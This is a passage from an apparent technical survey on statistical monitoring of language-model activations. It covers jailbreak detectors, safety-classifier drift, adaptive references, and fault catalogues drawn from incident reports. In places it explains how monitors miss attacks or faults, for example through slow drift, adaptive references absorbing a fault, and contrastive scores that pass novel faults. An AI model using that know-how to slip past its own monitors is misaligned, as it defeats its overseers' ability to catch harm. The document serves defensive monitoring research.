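This raised the average AUROC from 0.816 to 0.936 on Mistral and from 0.741 to 0.791 on Llama. Bob's prompts were common in the test set, so they strongly influenced the direction of greatest variance. A fault in one request per thousand would influence it much less, and a large group of harmless new users could determine the direction instead.

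*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* applies a related idea, the two-sample test, to jailbreaks. The test checks whether the hidden states of incoming prompts come from the same distribution as those of a reference set that contains no attacks. Such a test can find changes that a T² chart of batch averages would miss. If half the new prompts move by +3 standard deviations along a component and half by −3, the average doesn't change, but the variance rises from 1 to 10.

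The test detected attacks on Llama 3 significantly better than standard two-sample tests. It also returns the features that best distinguish the new batch, and these divided the jailbreaks into two groups in nearly perpendicular directions. Jailbreaks in one group wrap the harmful request in an elaborate scenario, while those in the other state it directly. Benign prompts showed the same division, so a batch lying along one of these directions wouldn't by itself be proof of an attack. Calibrating such a test controls how often it raises an alarm on unchanged traffic, but not how often it does so when harmless traffic has changed, because the two distributions then differ and the test correctly detects the difference.

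The closest experiment to a live stream is by Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*. Leong fed prompts one at a time to four safety classifiers, models that estimate the probability that a text is unsafe, and changed the source of the prompts at a known point. The monitor compares the latest $w$ classifier scores with a fixed reference by finding the largest gap between their cumulative distributions:

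$$D_w=\sup_x\left|\hat F_w(x)-\hat F_{\text{ref}}(x)\right| .$$

For example, if 90% of reference scores but only 70% of recent ones are below 0.5, the gap at that point is 0.2. The monitor raises an alarm when the largest gap exceeds a limit, which Leong set by running the monitor on unchanged streams.

Leong ran 800 tests with five kinds of change and windows of 100 or 200 prompts. In 86.8% of them, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without the change. With the 100-prompt window, the average delay was about 40 prompts. The new prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts were benign, so the tests measured how well the monitor detects a large, deliberate change in the scores. They didn't measure whether the classifiers had become less accurate, or whether the monitor could distinguish a short change from a lasting one.

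The result most relevant to a T² chart is that false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent on mixed traffic like that of a real service, unless Leong reset the limit using representative traffic. If the same factor applied, a T² chart planned for 7 false alarms a day would give about 38. Leong monitored a single output score, though, so the factor could be larger or smaller for activations.

### How often harmless novelty raises an alarm

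Min and colleagues give no false positive rate for the general reference that failed on emails and code questions. An operator would want that figure before a customer starts using a general assistant for email.

The best available figure comes from models that handle both images and text. Hua, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, examined JailDAM, a jailbreak detector that learns only from benign examples. In its original test, the benign prompts resembled those it had learned from, and 95% of the inputs it flagged were attacks. When Hua and colleagues added harmless inputs of kinds it had never seen, such as questions about medical images, the detector still caught about as many attacks, but only 57% of the inputs it flagged were attacks. False alarms rose from about 5 to about 72 for every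 100 attacks in the test.

Part of that rise comes from adding more harmless inputs, so other services can't assume the same rate. On a different test, with equal numbers of attacks and harmless inputs from many sources, JailDAM flagged 27% of the harmless ones. JailDAM uses the output of CLIP, a separate network that represents images and text, so a detector on the model's own activations might do better.

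Hua and colleagues tried an ordinary Mahalanobis distance on the activations of the vision-language model LLaVA. Fitted to 414 benign examples, it separated attacks from benign inputs with an AUROC of 0.994, far above most of the published detectors they compared it with. But they used the original, easier test, where all the benign inputs came from one dataset and all the attacks from others. A detector that only recognized the dataset would have scored just as well. They concluded that tests of this kind don't represent real use.

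Some studies treat harmless novelty as the thing to detect. Ettori, Darabi and colleagues (2025), in *EigenTrack*, follow a model's activations as it writes. At each step, their method collects the activations of the most recent tokens and calculates how much these vary in each direction. If $p_i$ is the share of the variance along direction $i$, one of its statistics is the entropy

$$-\sum_i p_i\log p_i ,$$

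which is larger when the variance is more evenly spread. With two directions, equal shares give 0.69 and shares of 90% and 10% give 0.33. A small network, trained on labeled examples, takes 22 statistics of this kind and follows them through the answer.

The normal inputs were general-knowledge questions and the anomalous ones were questions about European law. The best version of the detector separated them with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.96 on seven models. Nothing was wrong with the legal questions, so an operator who had just signed up a law firm would count all these detections as false alarms.

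The detector did nearly as well at finding invented answers, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.94. Ettori and colleagues explain both results by saying that unfamiliar questions and invented answers each make the pattern of variance look more like random noise. If so, an operator can't tell from the statistics alone whether the model is making things up or getting questions from a new kind of customer. The test for invented answers may itself have measured unfamiliarity, because Ettori and colleagues produced those answers by pairing a passage with an unrelated question.

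Distance from a reference therefore detects inputs that differ from the reference, and it detects harmful ones only when the harm makes them look different. How often harmless new inputs raise an alarm depends on how unfamiliar they are and on what the reference contains, so these rates wouldn't carry over directly to another service. Even harmless prompts of a familiar kind exceeded a nominal 10% limit up to 22% of the time. A lasting change, such as a launch in a new language, could put most of the new requests over the limit.

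### Detectors that also learn from bad examples

Hua and colleagues' solution is to measure distance to known attacks as well as to benign inputs. They fit a separate cluster to each dataset and compute

$$s(x)=\min_{b} D_b(x)-\min_{m} D_m(x),$$

where $D_b(x)$ is the Mahalanobis distance from input $x$ to benign cluster $b$, and $D_m(x)$ is its distance to malicious cluster $m$. A positive score means that the input is closer to the attacks.

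Suppose a benign cluster is centered at (0, 0) and a malicious cluster at (10, 0), each with variance 1 in both directions. A harmless request in a new language lies at (0, 10). It is 10 from the benign cluster, so a T² chart would raise an alarm. It is 14.1 from the malicious cluster, so its contrastive score is 10 − 14.1 = −4.1 and it passes. But a new kind of fault at (0, −10) gets the same score and also passes. The method reduces false alarms from novelty by ignoring departures that don't resemble a known attack, so an operator would lose the ability to catch unforeseen faults.

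When Hua and colleagues added the contrast to JailDAM, its AUROC rose from 0.789 to 0.915. Applied to LLaVA's own activations, the contrastive distance reached an AUROC of 0.986 and caught 97% of attacks. It initially failed to detect attacks that start innocently and escalate over several messages, which were missing from its training data, but it improved sharply after 5 to 10 examples. An operator who sees a new fault for the first time has at most one example.

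The contrastive distance also flagged 15% of harmless inputs on LLaVA and 24% on Qwen2.5-VL. Hua and colleagues chose a limit that balances missed attacks against false alarms, so a service could choose a stricter one. They used a small trained network to reduce the activations to 256 numbers before measuring distance. Using PCA instead made detection significantly worse, which suggests that the directions with the most variance are not the best ones for recognizing attacks.

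A detector that works well on one fault can work poorly on another. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, studied a model that controls a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle cut the robot's success rate from 57% to 17%. They trained a linear probe on the model's activations to recognize the steps just before a failure. The probe's AUROC was 0.972 on failed attempts with the rectangle, but fell to 0.689 when they shifted the camera image instead, without retraining the probe.

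The first figure is probably too high, since the probe's training and test runs used the same tasks and starting positions. The second is still better than chance, so the probe had learned something beyond the rectangle. Mahato and Ren also changed the colours of the image, which caused no failures in 100 attempts. They couldn't calculate an AUROC for that change, because the calculation requires some failures to compare with the successes. An operator who tests a monitor on a harmless change will have the same problem, and should count alarms instead.

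On normal images, the probe gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per attempt, although warnings were active on only 2.6% of steps. Some of these warnings may have been justified, because the robot often failed on normal images too. Even so, the result shows that a low warning rate per step can produce several interruptions in a single task.

*TrajGuard* uses a second language model to screen out the remaining false alarms. It averages a score contrasting benign and malicious clusters over eight layers and smooths the result with an EWMA as the first model writes. If the smoothed score stays above its limit for three tokens in a row, the system pauses and the second model checks the prompt and the partial answer. Across 12 kinds of jailbreak, the system stopped an average of 95% of attacks, with a false positive rate below 1.5%. The benign tests included 250 safe questions on sensitive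 subjects, which are among the harmless inputs most likely to resemble attacks.

The low false positive rate is for the whole system, in which the distance only determines when to check for harm and the second model does the classification. The rate therefore doesn't show that the distance alone can separate harm from novelty.

If the second model classifies the text as safe, TrajGuard resets the running average so that the same answer doesn't immediately raise another alarm, but it doesn't update the benign cluster. A new but acceptable kind of answer can therefore trigger the second model every time a user asks for one.

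## Admitting a new regime to the reference

Suppose the operator has decided, on evidence from outside the chart, that a lasting change is acceptable. For example, the company planned its launch in Japan, the fixed prompts trigger no alarms, and reviewers find nothing wrong with the Japanese answers. The chart will still alarm on the new traffic until the operator changes the reference.

If the reference isn't updated after a new regime starts, the chart soon becomes useless. Suppose one component has variance 1 and its mean shifts by 5. At a false alarm rate of 0.005, the T² limit is 7.9, and about 1,420 of the day's 1,440 observations exceed it. A real fault would go unnoticed among these alarms. But a monitor that adapts automatically to new data will also adapt to a fault that lasts long enough. The methods below differ in how much of the old reference they keep and how much data they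 need. All of them still need somebody to decide what belongs in the reference.

### Refitting from scratch

The operator can collect healthy data from the new regime, add it to the old data, and refit the mean, the components and the limits. This requires complete activations from both regimes. Recording 10,000 new requests at one a minute takes about a week.

Pooling the regimes can hide faults. In the earlier example, Japanese requests lie at a distance of 6 along one component and make up a third of the traffic. The pooled mean is 2 and the pooled variance is 9. If a fault moves an English request from 0 to 4, its T² is 16 on the original chart but only 0.44 on the pooled chart, the same as for a healthy English request at 0.

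Fitting only to the new regime avoids this, but then the chart fails when the old regime returns, which machine-learning researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Zhang and colleagues simulated a process with eight measurements, fitted PCA to its second regime and then switched back to the first. They re-centred and rescaled the data for the regime in use, but on average 44% of healthy observations still raised an alarm.

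### Recursive PCA and its half-life

Recursive PCA updates the reference a little with every observation, so the operator needn't store old data. It keeps a running mean $m_t$ and a running matrix of products $H_t$:

$$m_t=(1-\gamma)\,m_{t-1}+\gamma x_t,\qquad H_t=(1-\gamma)\,H_{t-1}+\gamma x_t x_t^{\top}.$$

The covariance is $S_t=H_t-m_t m_t^{\top}$, from which the software recomputes the components and their variances. The forgetting factor $\gamma$ sets how fast old data fade. After $k$ updates, an observation retains $(1-\gamma)^k$ of its original weight, so its half-life is

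$$k_{1/2}=\frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-\gamma)} .$$

With $\gamma=0.001$, the half-life is 693 observations, or about eleven and a half hours at one observation a minute. The estimates are then about as reliable as estimates from 2,000 independent, equally weighted observations. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.01 shortens the half-life to 69 observations but reduces the equivalent sample to 199, which is too few for a chart with many components.

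A fault disappears from such a chart much sooner than the half-life suggests. Suppose one component has mean 0 and variance 1, and a fault moves every observation to 5 and stays. With $\gamma=0.001$, and ignoring ordinary scatter around the two levels when computing T², the reference changes as follows:

| Minutes since the fault began | Reference mean | Reference variance | T² at the faulty level | T² at the healthy level |
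|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 25 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.15 | 1.7 | 13.7 | 0.01 |
| 78 | 0.38 | 2.7 | 7.8 | 0.05 |
| 1,440 (a day) | 3.8 | 5.5 | 0.25 | 2.6 |
| 10,080 (a week) | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 25 |

The alarm stops after 78 minutes because the faulty observations inflate the reference variance, although the reference mean has hardly moved. A bigger fault inflates the variance more, so even an enormous one would stop triggering the alarm within two hours. After a week the reference reflects the faulty state, so the chart raises an alarm when an engineer repairs the fault.

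One remedy is to update the reference only on observations that pass the monitoring test. *Adaptive monitoring for multimode nonstationary processes* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for industrial plants that updates its parameters only when all five of its statistics are below their limits. An abrupt fault then stops most of the updating, but so does an abrupt legitimate change. A slow fault still enters the reference. If a score drifts by 0.001 standard deviations a minute, it moves by about 10 standard deviations in a week, while the running mean trails it by only about 1. The drift pushes hardly any observations over the limit, so the updates continue.

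Recursive PCA has also done badly in plants that switch regime abruptly. Zhang, Zhou and Chen (2021), in *Self-learning sparse PCA for multimode process monitoring*, tested it on coal-grinding equipment at a Chinese power station, after updating it through three successive regimes. At least 99% of healthy readings raised an alarm in every regime, so its 100% detection rate doesn't show that it can recognize faults. Zhang, Zhou and Chen conclude that it couldn't separate normal regimes from faults.

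### A library of references, or a mixture

The operator can instead extend the earlier split by task and language into a library with one reference per regime. Admitting a new regime then adds a reference without changing the others. Collecting enough healthy data for a rare regime's reference may take months.

The software also has to choose which entry applies to each request. The safest way is to use labels such as the language or the customer. Without labels, it can compute T² against every entry and use the smallest value, but each new entry then adds another way for a fault to go undetected. For example, if a bug makes the activations for a Japanese request resemble those for an English one, T² against the English entry will be small and the software won't raise an alarm. With language labels, it would compare the request with the Japanese entry and detect the fault.

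A Gaussian mixture combines the regimes in one model,

$$p(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\mathcal N(x;\,m_k,\,S_k),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of traffic in regime $k$. Fitting alternates between two steps: estimate the probability that each observation belongs to each regime, then recompute every mean and covariance with those probabilities as weights. The chart can plot T² from the most probable regime. The corrupted activation that fell between two clusters in an earlier example, where a single ellipse gave it a T² of zero, scores 25 against either one.

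To add a regime, the operator normally refits the mixture on data from all regimes. The operator may also choose the wrong number of regimes $K$, and a recurring fault can still end up with its own cluster. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a mixture fitted to both regimes still flagged 23% of healthy observations when the first regime returned. A mixture of PCA models flagged only 1.8%, but it flagged about half of the observations from a similar regime it hadn't seen.

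### PCA that keeps earlier regimes

Continual-learning PCA tries to keep old regimes without keeping their data. When a second regime arrives, ordinary PCA would look for the directions $P$ that best reconstruct the new data $X_2$. Zhang and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from the old directions $P_1$:

$$\lVert X_2-X_2PP^{\top}\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\left[(P-P_1)^{\top}\,\Omega\,(P-P_1)\right],\qquad P^{\top}P=I .$$

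Each row of $X_2$ is one centred observation. The matrix $\Omega$ records how much each part of $P_1$ mattered for the first regime, so the fit can freely change the unimportant parts. If $\Omega$ is zero, the method is ordinary PCA and retains nothing from the first regime. If $\Omega$ is very large, the second regime has almost no effect on the fit.

In the simulation, this cut the false alarms on returning to the first regime from 44% to about 2.5%. On the coal-grinding equipment, with nine measurements a minute, the model was fitted to 2,160 readings from one regime and 1,080 from the next, then tested on a third. It raised no false alarms and flagged 98.4% of the readings taken during an air leak. Ordinary PCA fitted to the second regime flagged 91% of the healthy readings.

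The 2021 study made each component depend on only a few measurements and carried part of the old covariance into T²:

$$\Xi_i=P_i^{\top}\!\left(\eta\,S_i+(1-\eta)\,P_{i-1}\Xi_{i-1}P_{i-1}^{\top}\right)P_i .$$

$\Xi_i$ is the score covariance that T² divides by, $S_i$ is the covariance of the new data, and $\eta$ sets the share given to the new regime. The percentages of healthy readings that raised an alarm, in data from three temperature-related faults, were:

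| Method | Regime 1 | Regime 2 | Regime 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse PCA fitted to regime 3 | 75.8 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Continual sparse PCA | 1.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Mixture of PCA models | 6.6 | 7.0 | 41.1 |
| Recursive PCA | 99.5 | 100 | 100 |

The continual method still detected more than 99% of the faulty readings in each regime. On a second set of faults, in the machine that sorts the ground coal, the method flagged 14% of healthy readings in one regime. Sparse PCA fitted to that regime alone flagged 15%, so retaining the other regimes didn't cause the false alarms.

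These results depend on the regimes resembling each other, which is plausible when the same physical laws govern all of them but may not hold for a language model service. Two languages processed by the same model may be similar enough, but a new version of the model may not be, because its coordinates needn't mean what the old ones did.

The operator also has to know when the regime changed. In the 2020 work, Zhang and colleagues identified regime changes from the power station's coal plan and set-point changes. They then rescaled each new regime by the mean and standard deviation of a few early readings, assuming the plant was healthy then. If a fault begins with the new regime, subtracting that mean removes the fault from the data before they reach the chart.

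### Two speeds of adaptation

The methods so far don't specify when to adapt. *Learning, fast and slow* (Boca de Giuli, La Bella and Scattolini, 2025) uses T² charts to decide. Its subject is a simulated district heating network. Neural networks predict the system's 17 outputs, such as water temperatures, from its six inputs, such as customers' heat demand.

The slow part of the method keeps a library of networks, one per regime, and checks each new batch of data in three steps:

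1. It computes T² on the prediction errors. If at least 99.73% of the values are below the limit, nothing changes.
2. If too many exceed the limit, it computes T² on the inputs against each known regime. If the inputs match none of them, the method declares a new regime, collects a week of data and trains another network.
3. If the inputs do match a known regime, it concludes that the plant itself has changed, discards every network and starts again.

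The library weights each network's prediction by $1/T^2$, computed on the inputs. If the current input has a T² of 4 against one regime and 36 against another, the first network gets 90% of the weight.

The fast part is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that learns from the library's errors over the last two to four hours and corrects the next prediction. The chart in step 1 uses the errors before this correction. This is sensible because the correction could otherwise hide a lasting fault from the chart within hours.

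When demand rose from 100–300 kW to 150–350 kW, the first network's fit fell from 71% to 26%, where 100% is a perfect prediction. Both charts signalled, and the method added a second network. Over two days that covered both ranges, the library's fit was 69.5%, compared with 54.1% for a plain average of the two networks. A single network trained on both weeks of data reached 42.1%, which favours training separate models over pooling the data, at least in this simulation. The fast correction raised the library's fit to 92.9%.

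The control limit on the errors rose from 187.5 to 1,027.2 when the second network was added. The two limits aren't directly comparable because the reference errors also changed, but an operator should check whether a chart can still detect the old faults after such a refit.

Step 3 could add a fault to the reference, because a failing pump would produce unfamiliar outputs from familiar inputs. The method would then collect a week of data from the failing plant and train on it. Boca de Giuli and colleagues call this case rare, and none of their tests triggered it. For a language model, the equivalent is an alarm on the fixed prompts while the traffic looks normal. Step 2 has a smaller version of the same problem, because a pump can also fail in the first cold week of winter.

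### Adaptive monitors for AI systems

*AdaptiveGuard* is a small language model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe before they reach a larger one. It flags any prompt whose Mahalanobis distance from both classes exceeds the 99th percentile of distances in the training data, then trains on that prompt, changing only a small set of added parameters.

The detector found 95.5% of jailbreaks from ten families, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. When trained on one flagged prompt at a time, the system reached its best defence against a new family after a median of two updates (range 2 to 38). Its score on ordinary prompts stayed at about 85%, while retraining all the parameters lowered it to 80%.

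Every prompt used for those updates was a real attack, so treating each one as unsafe was always right. If the system flagged the first legitimate requests from Japan and trained on them as attacks, two updates might be enough for it to start blocking Japanese customers. The tests that trained one model on all ten families in turn measured its defence against each family just after training on it, so they don't show whether training on the tenth weakened its defence against the first. Each update also changes the activations from which the system computes its distances, so the operator may have to refit their means and covariance too.

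Leong tried a more cautious adaptation that leaves the safety classifiers unchanged. Conformal prediction uses labeled calibration examples to turn a classifier's score into a set of possible labels, intended to contain the right one 90% of the time. If the set holds both labels or neither, the system abstains. After a shift alarm, Leong gave more weight to the calibration examples that most resembled the new prompts, using a logistic classifier on activations to estimate the resemblance.

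This worked for one of the four classifiers. When paraphrased harmful prompts arrived, coverage (the share of sets that contained the right label) fell from 91% to 39.5% for DeBERTa, and the new weights raised it to 78.5%. For Llama Guard it fell from 89% to 17.5% and recovered only to 19%. With thousands of coordinates and a few hundred examples, the logistic classifier could separate old prompts from new ones perfectly. It scored every calibration example as equally unlike the new prompts, so all the weights were the same and adapting changed almost nothing. The logistic classifier also overfit, to a lesser degree, when there was no shift. Trained to separate two random parts of the same data, it was 94% accurate in training but close to guessing on held-out examples.

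Reducing the activations to 32 principal components before reweighting raised Llama Guard's coverage on a set of real jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5%, and ShieldGemma's from 69% to 89.5%. With 128 components, the weights collapsed again. The higher coverage figures need care because all the calibration examples were harmless and all the new ones harmful, so the answers changed along with the inputs, and reweighting can't be expected to correct for that. Coverage also counts any set that contains both labels as correct, and Leong didn't measure how often the system abstained.

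Prinster and colleagues (2025) combine monitoring and adaptation in *WATCH*, which, as Leong describes it, uses weighted conformal test martingales. The unweighted version converts each new score into a p-value, the share of calibration scores at least as extreme, and bets against the assumption that nothing has changed. In Leong's own version of such a test, each p-value multiplies the wealth by

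$$0.3\,p^{-0.7},$$

so a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 7.5 and one of 0.5 roughly halves it. A run of small p-values makes the wealth grow until it triggers an alarm. *WATCH* weights the calibration scores, so that it can adapt to mild shifts in the inputs and keep its alarms for other changes.

In an invented example, the calibration set has 900 English and 100 Japanese requests, and T² exceeds 20 for 9 of the English and 50 of the Japanese ones. A new request with a T² of 20 has a p-value of 5.9%. If half the traffic becomes Japanese, 25.5% of healthy requests will exceed 20, so p-values of 5.9% or less become more than four times too common and the wealth would probably grow. Weighting each Japanese example by 5 and each English one by 0.56 raises the p-value to 25.5%, the rate in the new mix. If a bug then raises T² on Japanese requests, the language weights don't correct for it, so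 the test can still raise an alarm. Korean requests would also tend to raise alarms, because the calibration set has no Korean examples to weight.

That separation depends on where the weights come from. If an operator estimates them from the activations, as Leong did, a bug that shifts the activations may look like a mild change in the inputs. Weights based on the text, or on labels such as language, avoid this unless the bug also changes the text or labels.

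### Safeguards

The first safeguard is a delay. New observations wait in a separate store for, say, two weeks before they can enter the reference, and the operator removes any that turn out to belong to an incident. With a seven-day delay, the fault in the table would have kept T² at 25 for a week, rather than raising an alarm for only 78 minutes. The delay helps only with faults that someone looks for, and it should be longer than the operator usually takes to discover one. That may be much longer than the cutoff between a short excursion and a lasting change.

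This is why a human should also approve each new regime. The 2025 method by Zhang and colleagues requires no approval. It declares a new regime and retrains on a few samples if the relations between measurements break and the plant's dynamics then settle. A fault that settles would also qualify, as it would under the rule based on slow features. The approver should see a sample of the requests, the results from the fixed prompts and the error rate, and should approve a narrowly defined regime. "Japanese requests to the support assistant" is a better entry than "all traffic since 3 March", which would also admit any bug that started that week. For planned changes, the approver can define the regime before it begins, much as the power station knew its coal plan in advance.

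Operator approval doesn't protect against a series of small changes that each look reasonable. If the operator accepts a shift of half a standard deviation every week, the reference has moved by 10 standard deviations after twenty weeks. Keeping a frozen copy of the original reference alongside the working one reveals the total shift. In the slow-drift example, the adaptive chart shows a gap of about 1, while T² against the frozen copy reaches 100 within a week. The frozen copy will trigger constant alarms on regimes the operator has since approved, so it is better suited to a weekly review than to paging an on-call engineer.

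Each admitted regime should also have an expiry date. An entry for exam season kept in the library all year will accept a surge of duplicated homework questions in February, even though a client bug may be sending them. Every entry should also expire when a new version of the model is installed.

Rollback requires saved versions because data is hard to remove from a running average. A snapshot of the mean and 100 components for a layer of 4,096 numbers takes only about 1.6 megabytes, so the operator can keep one for every day. Each snapshot should also include the limits, variances and component count, because an old limit applied to a new reference has no known false alarm rate. If an engineer later finds that a fault was present when somebody approved a regime, the operator can restore the last clean version and run the stored activations through it again. This may show that some requests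 that passed in the meantime needed attention.

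## Testing the monitor on known faults and known changes

An operator can't judge a monitor from its alarms in service, because nobody knows the true cause of many alarms and nobody investigates events that raised none. A test needs events with known causes, including short and lasting examples of both faults and legitimate changes. Providers' incident reports describe enough real events to start a catalogue, although most are lasting faults.

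### Faults in the serving software

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three overlapping bugs in the service that runs its Claude models. On August 5, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers configured for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic fixed the routing on September 4.

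The fault's effect on a T² chart would have depended on how far it moved the activations of misrouted requests, which Anthropic doesn't report. If they lay at distance 5 on a two-component chart with 100 requests a minute, misrouting 0.8% of requests would raise the T² of the minute averages by only 0.16, from its normal average of 2. Misrouting 16% would raise it by 64, far above the limit of 10.6. An operator who watched only the averages would probably have dated the fault to August 29, more than three weeks late. On a chart of single requests, the share above the limit would have risen from 0.5% to about 1.3% on August 5, so a daily count of alarms could have revealed the true start.

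Fixed prompts would have caught this bug only if they passed through the router. If an operator sent 20 an hour, each in a new session, the chance that at least one reached a wrong server in a given hour would be about 15% at first and 97% at the peak. Sending prompts straight to each server works better for finding faulty hardware, but it would have missed this bug because each server was working as configured.

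The other two bugs affected how the service chose tokens. From August 25, a misconfiguration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a Thai word could appear in an English answer. On Sonnet 4 the corruption lasted until September 2. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) notes that Anthropic had reported 56.5 hours of serving bugs on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. A rewrite of the token-selection code also exposed a compiler bug that could drop the most probable token. This bug occurred only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and its behaviour changed when engineers switched on debugging tools.

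The compiler bug took effect after the model's layers had run, so it would have changed only the activations that followed a wrong token. Feeding the model stored answers skips the step that contained the bug. To catch faults like this, the operator must have the model write new answers to some fixed prompts, and must repeat those prompts because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

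Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations, which would make it harder to replay them.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes problems in the company's coding tool. The underlying model service was unaffected, so prompts sent directly to it would have raised no alarm. In one bug, which lasted from March 26 to April 10, the tool was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once after a session had been idle for an hour, but it kept doing so on every later turn. A test conversation would have to sit idle for an hour and then resume to trigger this bug.

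On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, and removed it four days later after one evaluation showed a 3% drop. The instruction went out on the same day as a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, so a fault and a legitimate change began together. Anthropic found the cause by removing lines of the tool's instructions and measuring the effect of each. A test should include a pair like this, because a monitor that labels the whole departure as either a fault or a legitimate change will misclassify part of it.

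*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports a similar investigation at OpenAI into its coding agent, Codex. A bug in token selection made some answers switch language mid-sentence. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, which is a realistic minimum size for this type of fault in the test.

Every fault here with published dates lasted more than two days. A rule that treats any change lasting more than a day as legitimate would have accepted all of them. Providers probably don't write long reports about ten-minute faults, so this sample is biased, but it shows that lasting faults occur in real services.

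Some events, such as slowdowns, should not appear on an activation chart. OpenAI's *Increased latency for Codex compaction for a subset of users* (2026) describes a slowdown that was resolved 1 hour and 40 minutes after it was identified. If the answers were normal, the activations probably were too. An event also can't go in the catalogue until someone knows its cause. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), for example, opened with a list of affected services and no explanation.

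### Hardware faults

Published studies of hardware errors can supply the short faults that incident reports leave out. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped single bits while three open models answered questions. A flip in an activation imitates a calculation error and directly affects one pass through the model, while a flip in a stored weight imitates a memory error and affects every later calculation that uses that weight. On a live server, a weight error could last until someone reloads the weights, so a bit flip can cause either a short fault or a lasting one.

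Most bit flips did little harm. On a set of yes-or-no questions, calculation errors while Phi-3.5-mini produced its first token lowered its accuracy from 84.0% to 79.4%. The test should therefore record whether each injected error changed the answer, since missing a harmless one matters little to the operator.

The effect of a bit flip depends heavily on which bit is flipped. In the 16-bit format float16, flipping the lowest bit of 0.5 changes it by about 0.0005, while flipping the top exponent bit turns it into 32,768. Flips of that top bit cut Phi's accuracy on the same questions to 62.8%, while accuracy stayed above 80% for flips of any other bit. An operator can therefore set the size of the fault by choosing which bit to flip.

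Errors in early and middle layers tended to fade, while errors in the last three or four layers did more damage. A monitor on a middle layer would miss these late-layer errors at first. Huang and colleagues also saw DeepSeek's model sometimes switch from English to Chinese after an injected error. A rise in Chinese answers could therefore come from new customers, a software bug or bad hardware.

A test that used only single-bit flips would be too easy. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* reports that they were a minority of the bit-flip patterns in its simulated processor, which also produced infinities, zeros and "not a number" values. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) flips many bits in the model's weights at a chosen error rate, so the tester can also vary severity by changing that rate.

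### Changes the operator would accept

Codex also provides examples of legitimate changes in use. Tibo reports that users connected more tools over time, while the number of turns and tokens per session stayed fairly steady. A growing share of sessions also used compaction, in which the model summarizes a long conversation and continues from the summary. These changes would probably appear as slow drift in activations on live traffic, but not on fixed prompts. The increase in compaction is less clearly legitimate, because OpenAI found that answers got worse as the number of compactions in a session grew.

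The operator's logs can supply examples of changes in language, task and season. They are also the best source of short legitimate events, such as a surge of students before an exam, which are unlikely to appear in incident reports.

Some planned changes to the system are harmless but easy to detect. By comparing the tokens sent to the model across software versions, OpenAI found that its software had begun adding two extra newline characters around the description of the model's tools. It concluded that this didn't affect performance, but a sensitive chart on fixed prompts could still raise an alarm. Comparing tokens doesn't require activations, and it would also catch an update that wrapped every prompt in the wrong formatting.

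Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* describes compressing the weights of an open model, GLM 5.2, from 8 bits to 4. Scores on standard benchmarks fell by less than one percentage point, and Cloudflare treats the two versions as equivalent. It generates answers with the 4-bit weights but reads prompts with the 8-bit weights, so activations at the last prompt token wouldn't change. An operator who replays finished answers in parallel could also miss the change, because the server might process them with the 8-bit weights.

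Labels can also change with hindsight. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to reduce delays. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much faster answers for most tasks, so it would presumably have called the change legitimate. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7 after users complained, and said the March decision had been the wrong tradeoff. The catalogue should keep both labels with their dates, and evaluators should score the monitor against the operator's decision at the time.

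With a boundary of one day, the main events would probably show up as follows:

| Event | Kind | On live traffic? | On fixed prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests go to the wrong servers | Lasting fault | Faintly at 0.8%, clearly at 16% | Only through the router |
| Compiler bug drops the best token | Lasting fault | On generated tokens | Only if the model writes new answers |
| Tool keeps deleting old reasoning | Lasting fault | Perhaps, in resumed sessions | Only after an idle hour |
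| Instruction to be brief harms answers | Lasting fault | Yes | Only through the coding tool |
| Flipped bit in a stored weight | Lasting fault | On one server, if large enough | If they reach that server |
| Single calculation error | Short fault | On one request, if large enough | Almost never |
| Slow compaction with normal answers | Short fault | No | No |
| Students arrive before an exam | Short, legitimate | Yes | No |
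| Users connect more tools | Lasting, legitimate | As slow drift | No |
| Two extra newlines | Lasting, legitimate | Probably not | Yes |
| 4-bit weights for generation | Lasting, legitimate | Probably not | On generated tokens |
| Planned new model | Lasting, legitimate | Yes | Yes |

### Running the test

The operator first records several weeks of traffic, including the timing of each request, because timing affects how the servers group requests. The operator then replays this traffic through a separate copy of the service. Simulating a fault by adding a vector to saved activations would take less compute, but the tester would have to decide in advance where the fault appears, which is one of the things the test should show.

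*TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a useful model for the injections, although it tests forecasting methods instead of monitors. It defines each fault by measurable properties such as start, duration and size, sets five levels of difficulty, and compares every corrupted series with its clean original. For a monitor, the clean run shows which alarms would have occurred without the fault.

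They also place faults where a forecaster depends most on the data. For a monitor, the hard cases might include the morning rise in traffic or the hour of a software release. It makes sense to choose most start times at random, so that the results reflect ordinary use, and to report the hard cases separately.

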